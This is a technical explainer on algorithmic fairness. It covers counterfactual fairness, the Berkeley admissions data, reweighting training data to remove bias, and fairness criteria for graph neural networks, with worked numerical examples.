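Anthis and Veitch tested their results by adding a simulated sensitive attribute to the Adult income data and introducing each kind of bias. They trained a counterfactually fair predictor on each version and measured how far it was from meeting each group criterion.

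| Bias added | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased recording | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.816 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on the features | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each row, the gap is close to zero only for the criterion the theory predicts. With biased recording, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% versus 82.8%) but more accurate on the data without the added bias (82.0% versus 80.3%).

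### From a signature to an equivalence

Veitch and colleagues describe their signatures as necessary but not sufficient. A signature concerns distributions, so it can hold even when individual predictions change, as long as the changes balance out. Independence can also hold when S has an effect, because an omitted common cause of S and the features can mask that effect. In their experiments, penalizing violations of the matching signature during training made classifiers less sensitive to changes in the attribute, while a penalty based on the wrong signature sometimes made them more sensitive.

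Anthis and Veitch go further and write that a predictor is counterfactually fair "if and only if" it meets the matching criterion. Their result assumes that S has no causes in the model and no effect on the true outcome. It also assumes that the causal diagram is faithful, meaning that variables are independent only where the diagram implies it, never because effects happen to cancel.

That last assumption excludes the predictors in dispute. Silva's standardized score satisfies parity because its correction for S exactly cancels the difference between the groups, and a developer who trains a model to satisfy parity is looking for such cancellations. Anthis and Veitch's result therefore gives an auditor little reason to trust a model that someone has adjusted to pass the test.

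A counterfactually fair predictor has the calibration signature if it uses all the relevant information in W, as the most accurate fair predictor does, but not every fair predictor has it. A bank that tosses a coin for each applicant is counterfactually fair. But in the credit-history example, 70% of the approved customers with S = 0 would repay, against 86% of those with S = 1, so the coin is not calibrated.

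A violation counts as evidence of unfairness only if the diagram is right. Veitch and colleagues' parity result assumes that W and S are independent in the data when there is no selection. If family wealth is associated with race without being an effect of the applicant's own race, a predictor that uses wealth can be counterfactually fair and still fail parity.

### Testing the Berkeley admissions data

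The Berkeley admissions case is a standard example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend disappears or reverses when groups are pooled. Suppose a university has an easy department that admits 60% of men and 65% of women, and a hard one that admits 20% of men and 25% of women. If 80 of 100 men apply to the easy department and 80 of 100 women apply to the hard one, with the rest applying to the other department, the university admits 52 men and 33 women, although each department admits women at a higher rate.

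In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) ask which causal hypotheses can be tested with the real data. Let S be an applicant's sex, D the department and Y the admission decision. They assume that nothing in the diagram causes S and that there is no selection. Under these assumptions, full counterfactual fairness implies parity, which the pooled admission rates violate. But the dispute is about the direct arrow from S to Y, not the influence of sex through the choice of department.

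If D and Y have no hidden common cause, removing the arrow from S to Y leaves S → D → Y. We can then test the hypothesis that sex has no direct effect statistically, because it implies that S and Y are independent within each department. The original 1975 analysis found too little evidence to reject this independence. But failing to reject it does not prove fairness, for the same reason that parity does not.

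The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that a factor such as an applicant's state of residence might influence both department and admission. The department is then a collider, and comparing applicants within it can hide discrimination. Suppose a department admits 80% of strong men but 60% of strong women, and 40% of weak men but 20% of weak women. If a quarter of its male applicants and three quarters of its female applicants are strong, it admits half of each sex.

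Bhadane and colleagues therefore allow a hidden common cause of D and Y. Independence within departments is no longer the right test, but the hypothesis of no direct effect still has a consequence for the data. For every department d,

P(D = d, Y = 1 | S = s) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | S = s′) ≤ 1

where s and s′ are the two sexes, in either order. If sex has no direct effect, each person is someone whom department d would admit or someone whom it would reject, whatever their sex. The share of women who apply there and get in cannot exceed the share of people it would admit. The share of men who apply there and get rejected cannot exceed the share it would reject. Those two shares add up to 1, and they are the same for men and women because S is unconfounded.

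These conditions are a case of the instrumental-variable inequalities, which Judea Pearl derived in 1995. Bhadane and colleagues prove that any data satisfying them could have come from a model without a direct effect of sex, so no other test of the same three variables could rule out such a model when this one does not. They applied the test to the six largest departments. Starting from a neutral prior, they drew a million distributions, each with probability proportional to how well it fitted the data, and every one satisfied the inequalities. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these data.

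If applicants were spread over several departments, the test was almost certain to give this result. The sum in the inequality can never exceed the share of men who apply to a department plus the share of women who apply to it. If six departments each attracted a sixth of the men and a sixth of the women, the sum would be at most one third, even if every department admitted all the men and rejected all the women.

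## When does balancing the training data remove bias?

A developer can try to remove the association between S and Y, whatever its cause, from the training data before a model learns it. Balancing means weighting or sampling some cases more heavily than others until the data have the desired proportions. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) describes a widely used version by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders and the reasoning behind it. If a model's predictions are close to the true outcomes, and those outcomes are independent of S in the training data, then the predictions will probably be independent of S too. But a model predicts from the features, which can still carry information about S even when S and Y are independent.

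### Classes, groups or both

Class balancing gives each outcome the same total weight, and group balancing does the same for each value of S. Neither makes S and Y independent. In the table below, half of the people have S = 1 and half have Y = 1, so the classes and groups are already balanced, but S equals Y for 80% of people.

| S | Y | Share of the data | Share if S and Y were independent | Weight |
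|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Joint balancing produces the weights in the last column. If P is the original distribution, the balanced distribution Q is

Q(X, Y, S) = P(X, Y, S) × P(Y)P(S) / P(Y, S)

The weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625 for people with S = 0 and Y = 0, and 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5 for people with S = 0 and Y = 1. After weighting, each combination of S and Y makes up a quarter of the data. Weighting cannot add a combination that never occurs in the data. Because the weight depends only on a person's own S and Y, the features keep their original distribution among people with the same S and Y. In a network, a person's neighbours matter too.

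Balancing only the classes can make the groups unequal. Suppose 100 of 400 applicants repay, and all of them have S = 1. Of the 300 who default, 100 have S = 1, so each group has 200 members. Giving repayers and defaulters equal total weight raises the share of people with S = 1 from half of the original data to two thirds of the weighted data. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that class balancing makes the groups less equal whenever the imbalances and the association between S and Y have certain directions.

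A developer can reach Q by discarding cases from the large cells, drawing repeatedly from the small cells, or weighting the loss. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that weighting and repeated drawing are equivalent on average. All three methods lose precision. In the table above, discarding cases until the cells are equal leaves only 40% of the data. Weighting keeps all the data, but a weighted average is then about as precise as an unweighted average of 64% as many cases. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that when classes were balanced by weighting or repeated drawing, accuracy in the worst-served group collapsed during long training on celebrity photographs. The paper attributes this to the model overfitting to the few members of a minority group within the rarer class.

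### What a model trained on balanced data should achieve

Schrouff and colleagues mainly ask whether joint balancing produces a risk-invariant model, meaning one with the same risk (expected loss, such as the error rate) in every place they imagine using it. The association between S and Y can be stronger, weaker or reversed in these places, but the share of each outcome and the features of people with a given S and Y stay the same. A model that gives everyone the same prediction is risk-invariant too, so they also ask whether the jointly balanced model is optimal.

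The features can be split into three parts, which a model usually receives mixed together. Suppose a model identifies animals in photographs, and S is the landscape.

- **W** has a causal link to Y but none to S, like the shape of the animal.
- **B** has a causal link to S but none to Y, like the snow or grass in the background.
- **E** consists of entangled features, which have causal links to both. Fur colour, for example, depends on the kind of animal and on where it lives.

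Balancing works if two conditions hold in the balanced data. W must be a sufficient statistic for Y, which means that B and E don't improve the prediction of Y once W is known. W must also be independent of S among cases with the same Y.

Sufficiency ensures that the most accurate model on the balanced data uses only W. The independence condition ensures that cases with the same outcome have the same distribution of W whatever their S. Changing the association between S and Y therefore doesn't change the joint distribution of W and Y, or the model's risk, which depends only on that distribution. No other risk-invariant model can do better under any association between S and Y, because it would then also do better on the balanced data, where this model is already the most accurate.

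This argument shows that the model is optimal only among risk-invariant models. When S and Y are associated, a model that uses the association may be more accurate.

Developers would rather know before balancing whether it will work. Schrouff and colleagues therefore also give sufficient conditions on the original data:

- Among cases with the same S, B and E are independent of Y and W. They then reveal Y only by revealing S, which becomes useless once S and Y are independent.
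- Among cases with the same Y, W is independent of S. The weights depend only on S and Y, so they preserve this.

The diagram B ← S ← C → Y → W, where C is a hidden common cause and there are no entangled features, meets both conditions. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) had already proved the result for a single diagram of this kind, using the same weights. Schrouff and colleagues extended the analysis to other diagrams, several of which break the conditions. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) has the same goal and setting but does not use balancing. A language model rewrites each text at prediction time, changing only the parts that express S, such as the names and pronouns in a biography.

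### Digits and product reviews

Schrouff and colleagues tested the conditions on data they had altered themselves, so they knew the causal diagram. They trained a small neural network to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, and replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise, which stood for S. In the original training data, 95% of the images labelled as low digits had red noise, compared with 10% of those labelled as high digits. The table shows the results for this task and three others. "Unassociated data" means test data in which S and Y are independent, and the last column gives the accuracy for the group where it was lowest.

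| Task | Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on unassociated data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Original | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits | Jointly balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews | Class-balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews | Jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with a second confounder | Jointly balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
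| Digits with entangled colour | Jointly balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The theory predicts that balancing will work for the plain digits, where it more than doubled accuracy in the worst group. It also changed what the network stored. The researchers could identify the colour of the noise from the network's internal representation of each image 99.6% of the time after training on the original data, but no more often than chance after training on the balanced data.

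The reviews came from Amazon's clothing section, and the model predicted whether readers had found them helpful. To represent S, the researchers added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" and "my". Here the text causes the outcome, so the diagram contains W → Y ← C → S. One of the conditions fails because Y is a collider, which makes W and S associated among reviews with the same Y.

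Joint balancing still made the model fairer. The equalized-odds gap, the average difference between the groups' predictions for reviews with the same outcome, fell from 0.542 to 0.060. Accuracy on data like the training data fell from 65.8% to 57.4%, which Schrouff and colleagues describe as a large loss. But this comparison overstates the loss, because the class-balanced model could use the suffixes to predict helpfulness. On unassociated data, where the suffixes did not predict helpfulness, the jointly balanced model did slightly better. Combining balancing with a penalty, as described below, gives stronger evidence that balancing wastes information.

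### A second confounder

Balancing S and Y does not correct for attributes that the developer has not recorded. Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross to the left or right of each digit image, placing it on one side in 20% of the images labelled as low digits and 90% of those labelled as high ones. They then balanced only the colour of the noise. The network learned to use the cross, and its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 64.7% when the cross no longer predicted the label. Because the position of the cross was still somewhat correlated with the colour after balancing, the network also treated the two colours differently.

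*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays and worked better for one sex. Resampling the data by sex did not help. Other researchers later found that men's and women's X-rays differed in how often they showed chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which the model was using as signs of disease. Once they balanced the test images for drains and wires, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

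Alloula and colleagues built artificial versions of this problem. An attribute such as a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of one sex's images and 80% of the other's, while sex and diagnosis were independent. Weighting the data to balance sex and diagnosis jointly would therefore change nothing, because every weight would equal 1. They trained 306 models on images and text with different choices of which groups to balance, and some choices gave worse results than no correction. They conclude that a gap in accuracy between two groups is not a sufficient reason to balance those groups.

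### A feature that equals "Y or S"

Balancing can fail to remove bias when features are entangled, even with no other confounder and unlimited data. In a simple example from Schrouff and colleagues, S and Y are independent, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the only feature, X, is 1 if Y = 1, S = 1, or both.

| S | Y | X | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Correct |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Correct |
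| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | False positive |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Correct |

The four rows are equally common, so joint balancing gives every case a weight of 1 and changes nothing. X still predicts Y, because Y is always 0 when X = 0 and is 1 in two cases out of three when X = 1. The most accurate rule is therefore to predict 1 whenever X = 1.

For people with S = 0, X equals Y and the rule is always right. For people with S = 1, X is always 1, so the rule predicts 1 for everyone and is wrong about everyone with Y = 0. The false positive rate is 0% when S = 0 and 100% when S = 1, even though S and Y are independent. The rule also violates demographic parity, since it predicts 1 for half of the first group and all of the second. It isn't risk-invariant either, because its error rate depends on how S and Y are related. The rule would never be wrong if everyone with Y = 0 had S = 0, but it would be wrong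 about half the population if they all had S = 1.

In the digit version, the noise was blue if Y or S was 1 and red otherwise. The resulting model misclassified every image in the worst-served group. This result exaggerates the failure, because the test images came from the first digit experiment, in which colour depended only on S. In training, red noise had never appeared on an image labelled as a high digit, so the network probably learned to treat red as proof of a low one. But half of the high digits in the test images had red noise. The test therefore changed how the features were generated, as well as the association between S and Y.

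Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already identified this weakness and proposed a remedy in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They look for a representation of the features, r(X), such that S adds no information about Y once r(X) is known. X itself fails this requirement in the "Y or S" example because, among people with X = 1, everyone with S = 0 has Y = 1, but only half of those with S = 1 do.

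One of their own examples has two features:

X₁ = Y − S + noise and X₂ = Y + S + noise

X₁ and X₂ both depend on S, but their sum does not, so r(X) = X₁ + X₂ meets the requirement. The method first balances the data, then trains a network to find the representation that best predicts Y, with a penalty if Y and the representation together contain any information about S. In the "Y or S" example, only a constant representation meets the requirement, because there is no second feature to cancel the influence of S.

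Puli and colleagues trained models on data in which S and Y agreed 90% of the time, then tested them on data in which the relationship was reversed. With ordinary training on the unbalanced data, a model classifying coloured digits was right 10% of the time. Their method reached 75%, the highest accuracy possible from the digits' shape alone. Accuracy rose from 66% to 83% in distinguishing water birds from land birds, and from 37% to 61% in detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the representation and how much from balancing.

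### Why balancing differs from deleting an arrow

Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing does not always remove the unwanted path between S and Y from the causal diagram while leaving everything else unchanged, though researchers often think of it that way. It does so for the plain digits but not for the reviews.

An example with invented counts for 400 reviews shows what goes wrong. Let W be 1 if a review is detailed, and suppose a hidden common cause makes reviews with S = 1 more likely to be rated helpful.

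| | S = 0: helpful | S = 0: not helpful | S = 1: helpful | S = 1: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed (W = 1) | 50 | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| Brief (W = 0) | 10 | 90 | 50 | 50 |

Half of the reviews in each group are detailed, so W and S are independent. Deleting the arrow from the common cause to S would leave them independent.

Balancing has a different effect. Of the 200 reviews with S = 0, 60 are helpful, and independence requires 100, so each helpful review gets a weight of 100/60. The 140 unhelpful ones each get 100/140. For S = 1, the weights are reversed. Detailed reviews then make up 60% of the weighted reviews with S = 0, but 40% of those with S = 1. This is because helpful reviews get more weight in the group where they are rare, and most of these are detailed.

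S also remains useful for prediction. Among detailed reviews in the balanced data, 70% of those with S = 0 and 79% of those with S = 1 are helpful. In the original data the figures were 50% and 90%, so balancing has reduced the gap from 40 percentage points to 9. A model that can recognise S from the suffixes will still use it.

### Adding a penalty

With or without balancing, a developer can penalize a model during training when its predictions violate a chosen independence condition. The right condition depends on the causal setting, as the previous section explained, and for the reviews it is demographic parity. In the original data, W and S are independent, so a model can satisfy parity and still use everything in W. Balancing makes W differ between the groups, so the same penalty then discourages the model from using W, even though it should rely on that feature.

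Schrouff and colleagues observed this in the Amazon experiment. They tested each model on data sets with different associations between S and Y. With the original training data, a medium or strong penalty made accuracy nearly the same on all of them. With balanced training data, medium penalties made accuracy vary more, and the models were less accurate overall than those trained on the original data with a similar penalty.

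For the digits, the right independence condition is equalized odds, which the weights leave intact. Adding the penalty to balanced data made little difference for the plain digits, where balancing had already succeeded. With entangled colour, a moderate penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group, apparently because the network began to use the digit's shape. With the green cross, the penalty reduced accuracy in the worst group to chance, and Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the network relied only on the cross.

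For the setting in their diagram, Makar and colleagues recommend combining weights with a penalty on differences between the groups in the network's internal representation of the features. Without the weights, this penalty would discourage the model from using W, because W and S are associated through Y in the original data. The weights alone would remove the dependence on S given unlimited data, but in a small sample a few heavily weighted cases can make the results unstable. The penalty reduces this instability. Combined with the weights, it rules out only models that depend on S, so it does not rule out the best risk-invariant model.

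### Diagnosing a failure in celebrity photographs

Developers rarely know the full causal diagram, but Schrouff and colleagues show how they might still work out why balancing has failed. Their example uses photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour and perceived gender, and the task is to recognise blond hair. About 7% of the people labelled male have blond hair, compared with half of the others. The table gives results on balanced test data.

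| Training | Accuracy | Worst group | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, after training on other images | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Original data with a penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

Balancing helped a great deal but left a gap of more than 16 points between overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst group. The researchers assumed that hair colour affects the image and not the reverse, which left three possible explanations for the gap: a poor internal representation, entangled features or another confounder.

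They first trained the network on a large collection of other images to improve its representation. Accuracy rose, but the equalized-odds gap hardly changed, so they looked for another cause. Next they trained on the original data with an equalized-odds penalty. If entangled features were the problem, accuracy in the worst group should have improved, as it had for the digits. Instead it fell to 14.6%, as one would expect if there were another confounder.

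The researchers inferred a confounder by ruling out other explanations, but they did not identify it. They checked the other recorded attributes, such as wearing a hat, and saw no major pattern in the balanced data. They suggest that several small effects may add up, or that the cause may be unrecorded. The penalized model also shows the risk of relying on a single measure of fairness. It nearly satisfied equalized odds while getting most of one group wrong, which suggests that it did about equally badly for both genders on one hair colour.

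### When the groups really differ

In the cases so far, the association between S and Y was a nuisance, but a disease may really be more common in one group. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, with correctly recorded outcomes. They applied Kamiran and Calders' weights, the same weights as in the formula for Q, and created 3,000 data sets for each of several combinations of group size and disease rate.

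For a logistic regression that includes S and has the right form, they show that in large samples the weights shift every prediction in group s by

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | S = s)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose 20% of patients belong to a group in which 13.5% have the disease, and 10% of everyone else has it. The overall rate is then 10.7%, and the shift for the smaller group is about −0.26. A member with a true risk of 54% gets a prediction below 48%, so a model that flags anyone above 50% misses them. The overall rate always lies closer to that of the larger group, so the smaller group gets the larger shift.

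In this condition, the share of cases that the model missed in the smaller group rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. When the group with the higher rate was the majority, the increase was 2 percentage points. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the smaller group doing worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for each of the six model types tested, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice these changes.

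Balancing did not even achieve demographic parity. The gap between the groups' flag rates fell only from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points, because the shifts removed just the overall difference between the groups' log-odds, which was about 0.34. Between otherwise identical patients from different groups, the difference in log-odds was 0.7.

The same shift could help if the records were wrong. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors are less likely to screen for in women from minority groups. The recorded rate among these women may therefore be too low, in which case balancing would raise their predicted risk towards the true level. Developers therefore need to know why S and Y are associated before they can tell whether balancing will help.

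Balancing can also make little difference. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studied the simpler practice of changing a group's share of the data, which it varied from 0% to 100%. The share affected accuracy for the group only if the model's internal representation separated the groups among cases with the same outcome. In two large radiology models adapted to a new task, balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised average group accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

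### Which fairness criteria balancing secures

Schrouff and colleagues prove that if W is independent of S among people with the same Y, a predictor that uses only W satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration in the balanced data. Most of these properties do not carry over to the people the model will make decisions about.

The bank from the first section shows why. It approved 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, but 80% of one group repaid and only 50% of the other. Suppose the bank approves applicants exactly when their record W is good.

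| | Balanced data, both groups | Actual applicants, S = 0 | Actual applicants, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Defaulters approved | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All applicants approved | 65.5% | 76% | 55% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 89% | 95% | 82% |

Equalized odds still holds because the weights don't change the distribution of features among people with the same S and Y. Parity and calibration hold only if repayment is equally common in both groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that this is unavoidable, because features that satisfy both parity and equalized odds carry no information about the outcome when the groups' outcome rates differ.

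A penalty can extend these guarantees, but only if it enforces the right independence. Enforcing equalized odds on balanced data secures all three criteria on that data, but enforcing parity does not, as Schrouff and colleagues show with three fair coins. Let Ŷ be 1 if the first and second coins match, Y be 1 if the first and third match, and S be 1 if the second and third match. Any two of these variables are independent, so the data are balanced and parity holds. But among people with Y = 1, Ŷ always equals S, so equalized odds fails.

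Balancing does not ensure counterfactual fairness. Suppose a bank's software misreads the payment records of 10% of applicants of each race as the opposite of what they are, but the errors would affect different people if their race were different. For example, the software might confuse applicants who have similar names. A prediction based on these readings is right 90% of the time however strongly S and Y are associated, so it is risk-invariant. In the balanced data it also satisfies parity, equalized odds and calibration. Yet 20% of applicants would have received a different prediction if their race had been different. As with worlds A and B, this cannot be detected from the data. Balancing changes the weight of each person in the data, but adds no information about what would have happened to that person with another value of S.

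Puli and colleagues object to counterfactual fairness in this setting because requiring predictions not to vary with S can reduce accuracy. A feature that depends only on S may help a model interpret the other features. The objection is reasonable when S is the background of a photograph, but less so when S is a person's race.

Anthis and Veitch prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor on the biased data is also the most accurate predictor of any kind in the population without selection, provided that selection on the outcome created the association and left the share of each outcome unchanged. They assume there are no entangled features, meaning features that are affected by S and also help determine the outcome. When S is race, however, most of a loan application may be entangled, because race may affect schooling, income and credit history, which may also help determine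 who repays.

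## What changes when the people are connected in a network?

The first section showed that averaging over neighbours can reveal a person's group when a feature differs widely between groups. With enough homophily, this also happens when the difference is small.

### How ties reveal the attribute

Suppose a feature averages 0 in the group with S = 0 and 0.5 in the group with S = 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Each person has ten neighbours, and on average nine of them belong to that person's own group.

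1. The neighbours of a person with S = 1 have an average of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and those of a person with S = 0 have an average of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.4.
2. Averaging ten independent values divides their standard deviation by √10, so it falls from 1 to about 0.32.
3. The gap between neighbourhood averages is therefore 0.4 / 0.32, or about 1.25 standard deviations.

If we guess a person's group by checking which side of the midpoint a value falls on, we are right about 60% of the time using the person's own feature and 73% of the time using the average of their neighbours' features.

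If a share h of each person's k neighbours are in that person's group, averaging over the neighbours multiplies the gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations, by about (2h − 1)√k. The gap therefore grows if more than about two thirds of ten neighbours share the person's group, or more than 55% of 100 neighbours. A second layer adds to the effect. If the ten neighbours' own neighbours were 100 different people, their average would differ between the groups by 3.2 standard deviations.

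This calculation assumes that neighbours resemble each other only through their group. If their features were also correlated at 0.2 within groups, averaging would cancel less of the variation, and the gap after one layer would be about 0.76 standard deviations.

Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, looked for this leak in data from the social network Pokec. They trained two neural networks, identical except that one used message passing, to predict a label without access to S. They then tried to predict S from each network's internal representations. With the ordinary network, they could do no better than assign everyone to the majority group. With message passing, the predictions were much more accurate for people whose neighbours mostly belonged to the minority.

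Lin and colleagues also prove that message passing pulls the biased part of people's representations towards a central point, and does so faster when people have more neighbours. This matches step 2 but does not prove that bias grows, because the proof covers random networks in which ties form regardless of attributes. In such a network, everyone has the same mix of groups among their neighbours, so averaging would also bring the two groups' centres together. Amplification requires homophily, which is why the formula contains 2h − 1.

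Homophily can separate the groups even if a feature is evenly distributed at the start. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a toy network. If two clusters have few ties between them, repeated averaging pulls everyone towards their own cluster's average, and the two averages are rarely exactly equal.

### Balanced people, unbalanced neighbourhoods

Joint balancing does not fix this, because each person's weight depends only on their own S and Y. A person with a weight of 2.5 counts two and a half times in the training loss, but only once in each neighbour's average.

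The invented counts below describe 400 borrowers, with 100 for each combination of S and Y. S and Y are already independent, so joint balancing would give everyone a weight of 1.

| Group | Outcome | Contacts mostly S = 0 | Contacts mostly S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | repaid | 95 | 5 |
| S = 0 | defaulted | 80 | 20 |
| S = 1 | repaid | 40 | 60 |
| S = 1 | defaulted | 10 | 90 |

Of the 225 people whose contacts mostly have S = 0, 135 (60%) repaid, compared with 65 (37%) of the other 175. A bank that looks only at contacts and approves anyone with a better than even chance of repaying would approve 175 of the 200 people with S = 0 but only 50 of the 200 with S = 1. The contacts act as an entangled feature, which balancing cannot correct.

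### Removing ties during training

A developer can instead change which ties the model uses. *FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) draws a new random copy of the network for each pass through the training data. The copy keeps each tie between groups with probability ½ + δ and each tie within a group with probability ½ − δ, where the developer chooses δ. When δ is 0, the method drops half of all ties at random, and when δ is ½, it removes every tie within a group and keeps all the others.

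At δ = 0.4, someone with nine contacts in their own group and one in the other keeps an average of 0.9 contacts from each group in the copy. At δ = ½, they keep only the contact from the other group. In the earlier example, that contact's feature would reveal the person's group as accurately as the person's own feature does, but in reverse. No single δ balances everyone's contacts. At δ = 0.4, someone with five contacts in each group would keep an average of 0.5 from their own and 4.5 from the other. Lin and colleagues object that the method therefore cannot guarantee balanced neighbourhoods.

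Their own method, BeMap, balances each neighbourhood separately, counting the person as a member of it.

1. Before training, give each person a score that is higher the more evenly the two groups are represented around them, within as many steps as the model has layers.
2. In each pass through the data, sample members of the larger group in each neighbourhood until the two groups are equal in number. Favour neighbours with high scores, because their own surroundings are more mixed.
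3. If a neighbourhood contains only one group, keep a quarter of the neighbours, or four if that is more. This cannot balance the neighbourhood, but averaging over fewer people reveals their group less clearly.
4. Run message passing on the sampled neighbourhoods.

Lin and colleagues prove that if all neighbourhoods have the same ratio of groups, the biased part of the representations has the same centre for everyone. Any common ratio would work, but an extreme one would require deleting many ties, so they chose equal numbers. This can still remove most of a person's ties. For the person with nine contacts in one group and one in the other, a balanced sample contains only two people, although the theory requires at least four.

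The proof again assumes that ties form regardless of attributes, so that a person's contacts in each group are typical of that group. In a real network, White people who have many Black contacts may differ from other White people. If they do, sampling equal numbers from each group would not guarantee equal averages.

Removing ties from the training data also doesn't undo the effects those ties have already had. If the race of the people around an applicant affected the applicant's schooling or credit record, that effect is now part of the applicant's own features. Both methods aim for predictions that are statistically independent of S, but neither estimates what the features would have been under different values of S.

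### Three definitions of fairness in a network

Suppose credit scores follow the equation

X = 700 − 20S − 40N + U

where N is the share of a person's contacts who have S = 1, and U averages zero in both groups. On average, three quarters of a person's contacts share the person's group. The bank uses X as its prediction. One applicant has S = 1, three contacts out of four with S = 1, and U = 10, which gives a score of 660. The table shows how the score would respond to different changes.

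| What changes | Applicant's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 660 |
| S in the applicant's file, with everything else fixed | 660 |
| The applicant's S, with its effect on X | 680 |
| The applicant's S, with its effects on X and on who the contacts are (one in four now has S = 1) | 700 |
| The contacts' S, from 1 to 0 | 690 |
| Everyone's S, to 0 | 710 |
| Everyone's S, to 1 | 650 |

**Flipping one person's attribute.** *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) introduced a training method called NIFTY. Its fairness criterion requires a person's representation to stay the same when we flip their S and leave all other features and ties unchanged. The bank passes because it never uses S directly. The criterion is easy to check and needs no causal model. Dong and colleagues describe the usual measure, the percentage of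 people whose predicted label changes after the flip.

But this criterion tests only how the model uses S as an input. It can also reject a counterfactually fair predictor. For example, the predictor X − S is counterfactually fair when X = S + U, but flipping S while holding X fixed changes the prediction.

**Changing anyone's attribute and letting the effects follow.** Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, object that the flip ignores the influence of neighbours' attributes and assumes that S affects neither features nor ties. Their own criterion considers every way of assigning values of S to the people in the network. For every person i and any two assignments s′ and s″, it requires

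P((Zᵢ)_{S←s′} | X, A) = P((Zᵢ)_{S←s″} | X, A)

Zᵢ is person i's representation, X is now everyone's recorded features, including S, and A is the recorded ties. Features and ties respond to the new values of S. The bank fails the fairness test because this applicant's score ranges from 650 to 710 across assignments of S. A network of 1,000 people has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible assignments, too many to check, so researchers approximate the measure, as Dong and colleagues explain.

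**Giving everyone the same value.** Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, compare average predictions under two interventions on the whole network:

E[h(X) | do(everyone's S = 1)] = E[h(X) | do(everyone's S = 0)]

Here h is the classifier, and the ties between people stay fixed. In the example, the average score would be 640 if everyone had S = 1 and 700 if everyone had S = 0, so the bank misses the fairness criterion by 60 points. Of these, 20 come from people's own attribute and 40 from their contacts' attributes.

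Only Ma and colleagues' criterion is fully counterfactual. NIFTY's flip shows what the model would do with a different input, which is what it would have done had the person's S been different only if S affects nothing else. Dai and colleagues' criterion is interventional because it compares averages. The bank that approved applicants when U = S would satisfy it, even though every decision depended on S. If both criteria use the same causal model, a classifier that satisfies Ma and colleagues' also satisfies Dai and colleagues', but the reverse does not hold.

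### When a contact's race affects the prediction

Ma and colleagues say it would be a serious ethical issue if a bank's decision depended on the race of an applicant or of the applicant's close contacts. The original definition of counterfactual fairness does not always forbid using the contacts' race. If an applicant's race has no influence on who their contacts are, the contacts' race is not a descendant of S, and a predictor may use it. The same loophole let a predictor use the race of an applicant's mother. Ma and colleagues close it by protecting everyone's attribute at once.

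Two White applicants with identical records apply for a loan, and the bank rejects the one whose friends are Black. That applicant cannot claim that a person of another race in their place would have got the loan, but can still complain that race decided the outcome. If the bank used the friends' race only as a signal, this complaint seems as serious as one about the applicant's own race.

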